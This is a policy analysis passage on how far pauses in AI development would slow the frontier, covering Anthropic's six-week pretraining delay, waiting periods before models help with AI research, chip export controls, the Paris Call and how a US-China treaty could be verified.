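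Other things would push *r* up. An American pause would free chips, and if the government let companies sell or rent them abroad, rivals could buy the computing they lack. Researchers who left would take their knowledge with them. Rivals may also be using AI to speed up their own research. China's government could either put more money into a race or slow down too.

The bill directs the government to use export controls and agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, and these measures would matter more than its domestic terms if the pause lasted for years. If it lasted five years, like the EU's halt on GM crops, and a rival started six months behind and moved at half the frontier's previous pace, the pause would delay the frontier by three years and leave the rival two years ahead.

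### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently tried a small delay by itself. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

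Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland expects a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The formula would have given a much larger figure because it assumes that the leader stops everything. If Anthropic led by at least six weeks, a six-week stop would delay the frontier by six weeks. But Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work. Its researchers can keep improving methods and existing models, and the later start may let the new model benefit from what they learn. Anthropic's American competitors are also continuing their work.

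Sceptics doubt that the delay set Anthropic back even that much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, but other commenters thought that faking a public promise of this kind would be dangerous because employees would expose it.

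Another measure in the same essay may slow development more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with AI research, and Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Because each model helps to build the next, the delays accumulate. Lifland estimates that if companies waited 14 days from now on, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from one group's model, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain.

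### What could spread restraint

Displacement matters less if other countries hold back too. Many industry leaders say they would slow down on that condition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei made a similar statement in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. If they mean it, the obstacle is that nobody wants to stop first. Casar would make the pause compulsory, arguing that leaving companies to set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

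Fear of losing foreign customers stopped GM wheat in North America in 2004, though no government had banned it. AI developers also want foreign customers, and the EU can require them to test their models as a condition of selling there. But wheat buyers could easily use the ordinary crop instead, while AI buyers usually want the most capable model they can get. China's home market is also large enough to support its developers. A country can therefore use access to its market to impose safety duties on foreign companies, but this is unlikely to make them stop building AI.

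Companies also copy each other to attract staff. Amodei says that when recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he told them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and those companies often then took more interest in the practice. Anthropic also volunteered to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and a White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry. This is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence, and a company gives up far less by adopting these practices than by pausing development.

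**Control of chips** is the strongest lever, because a few companies in the United States and allied countries make nearly all of the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The controls also directly affect *r*. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Amodei's essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both support three bills to tighten the controls, among them the Chip Security Act, which aims to make chip smuggling harder by requiring sellers to be able to check where the chips are.

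An earlier bill from Sanders would also use chip exports to spread rules to other countries. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards. A company could then not use new American chips to escape the pause by building in a country without such safeguards.

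The controls give China a reason to build its own industry and to distrust American proposals for a joint slowdown. They will also weaken as Chinese factories improve, although Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. If an American government wanted to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, it would have the most to offer in the next few years.

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement could help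 governments learn about accidents, but no signatory agreed to stop any development.

The United States and China are the countries that matter most for a treaty to pause AI development. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. In the same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which would require much less than a pause and may be easier to get.

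A treaty to pause AI development would need a way to catch cheating. The 1987 treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev relied on inspectors who watched both sides destroy their missiles. Large data centres are at least as hard to hide as missiles, and Cottier and Bye estimated the size of one from commercial satellite images without anyone's permission. But their highest estimate was almost four times their lowest, and the images could not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the data centre or to records that its operator could not falsify.
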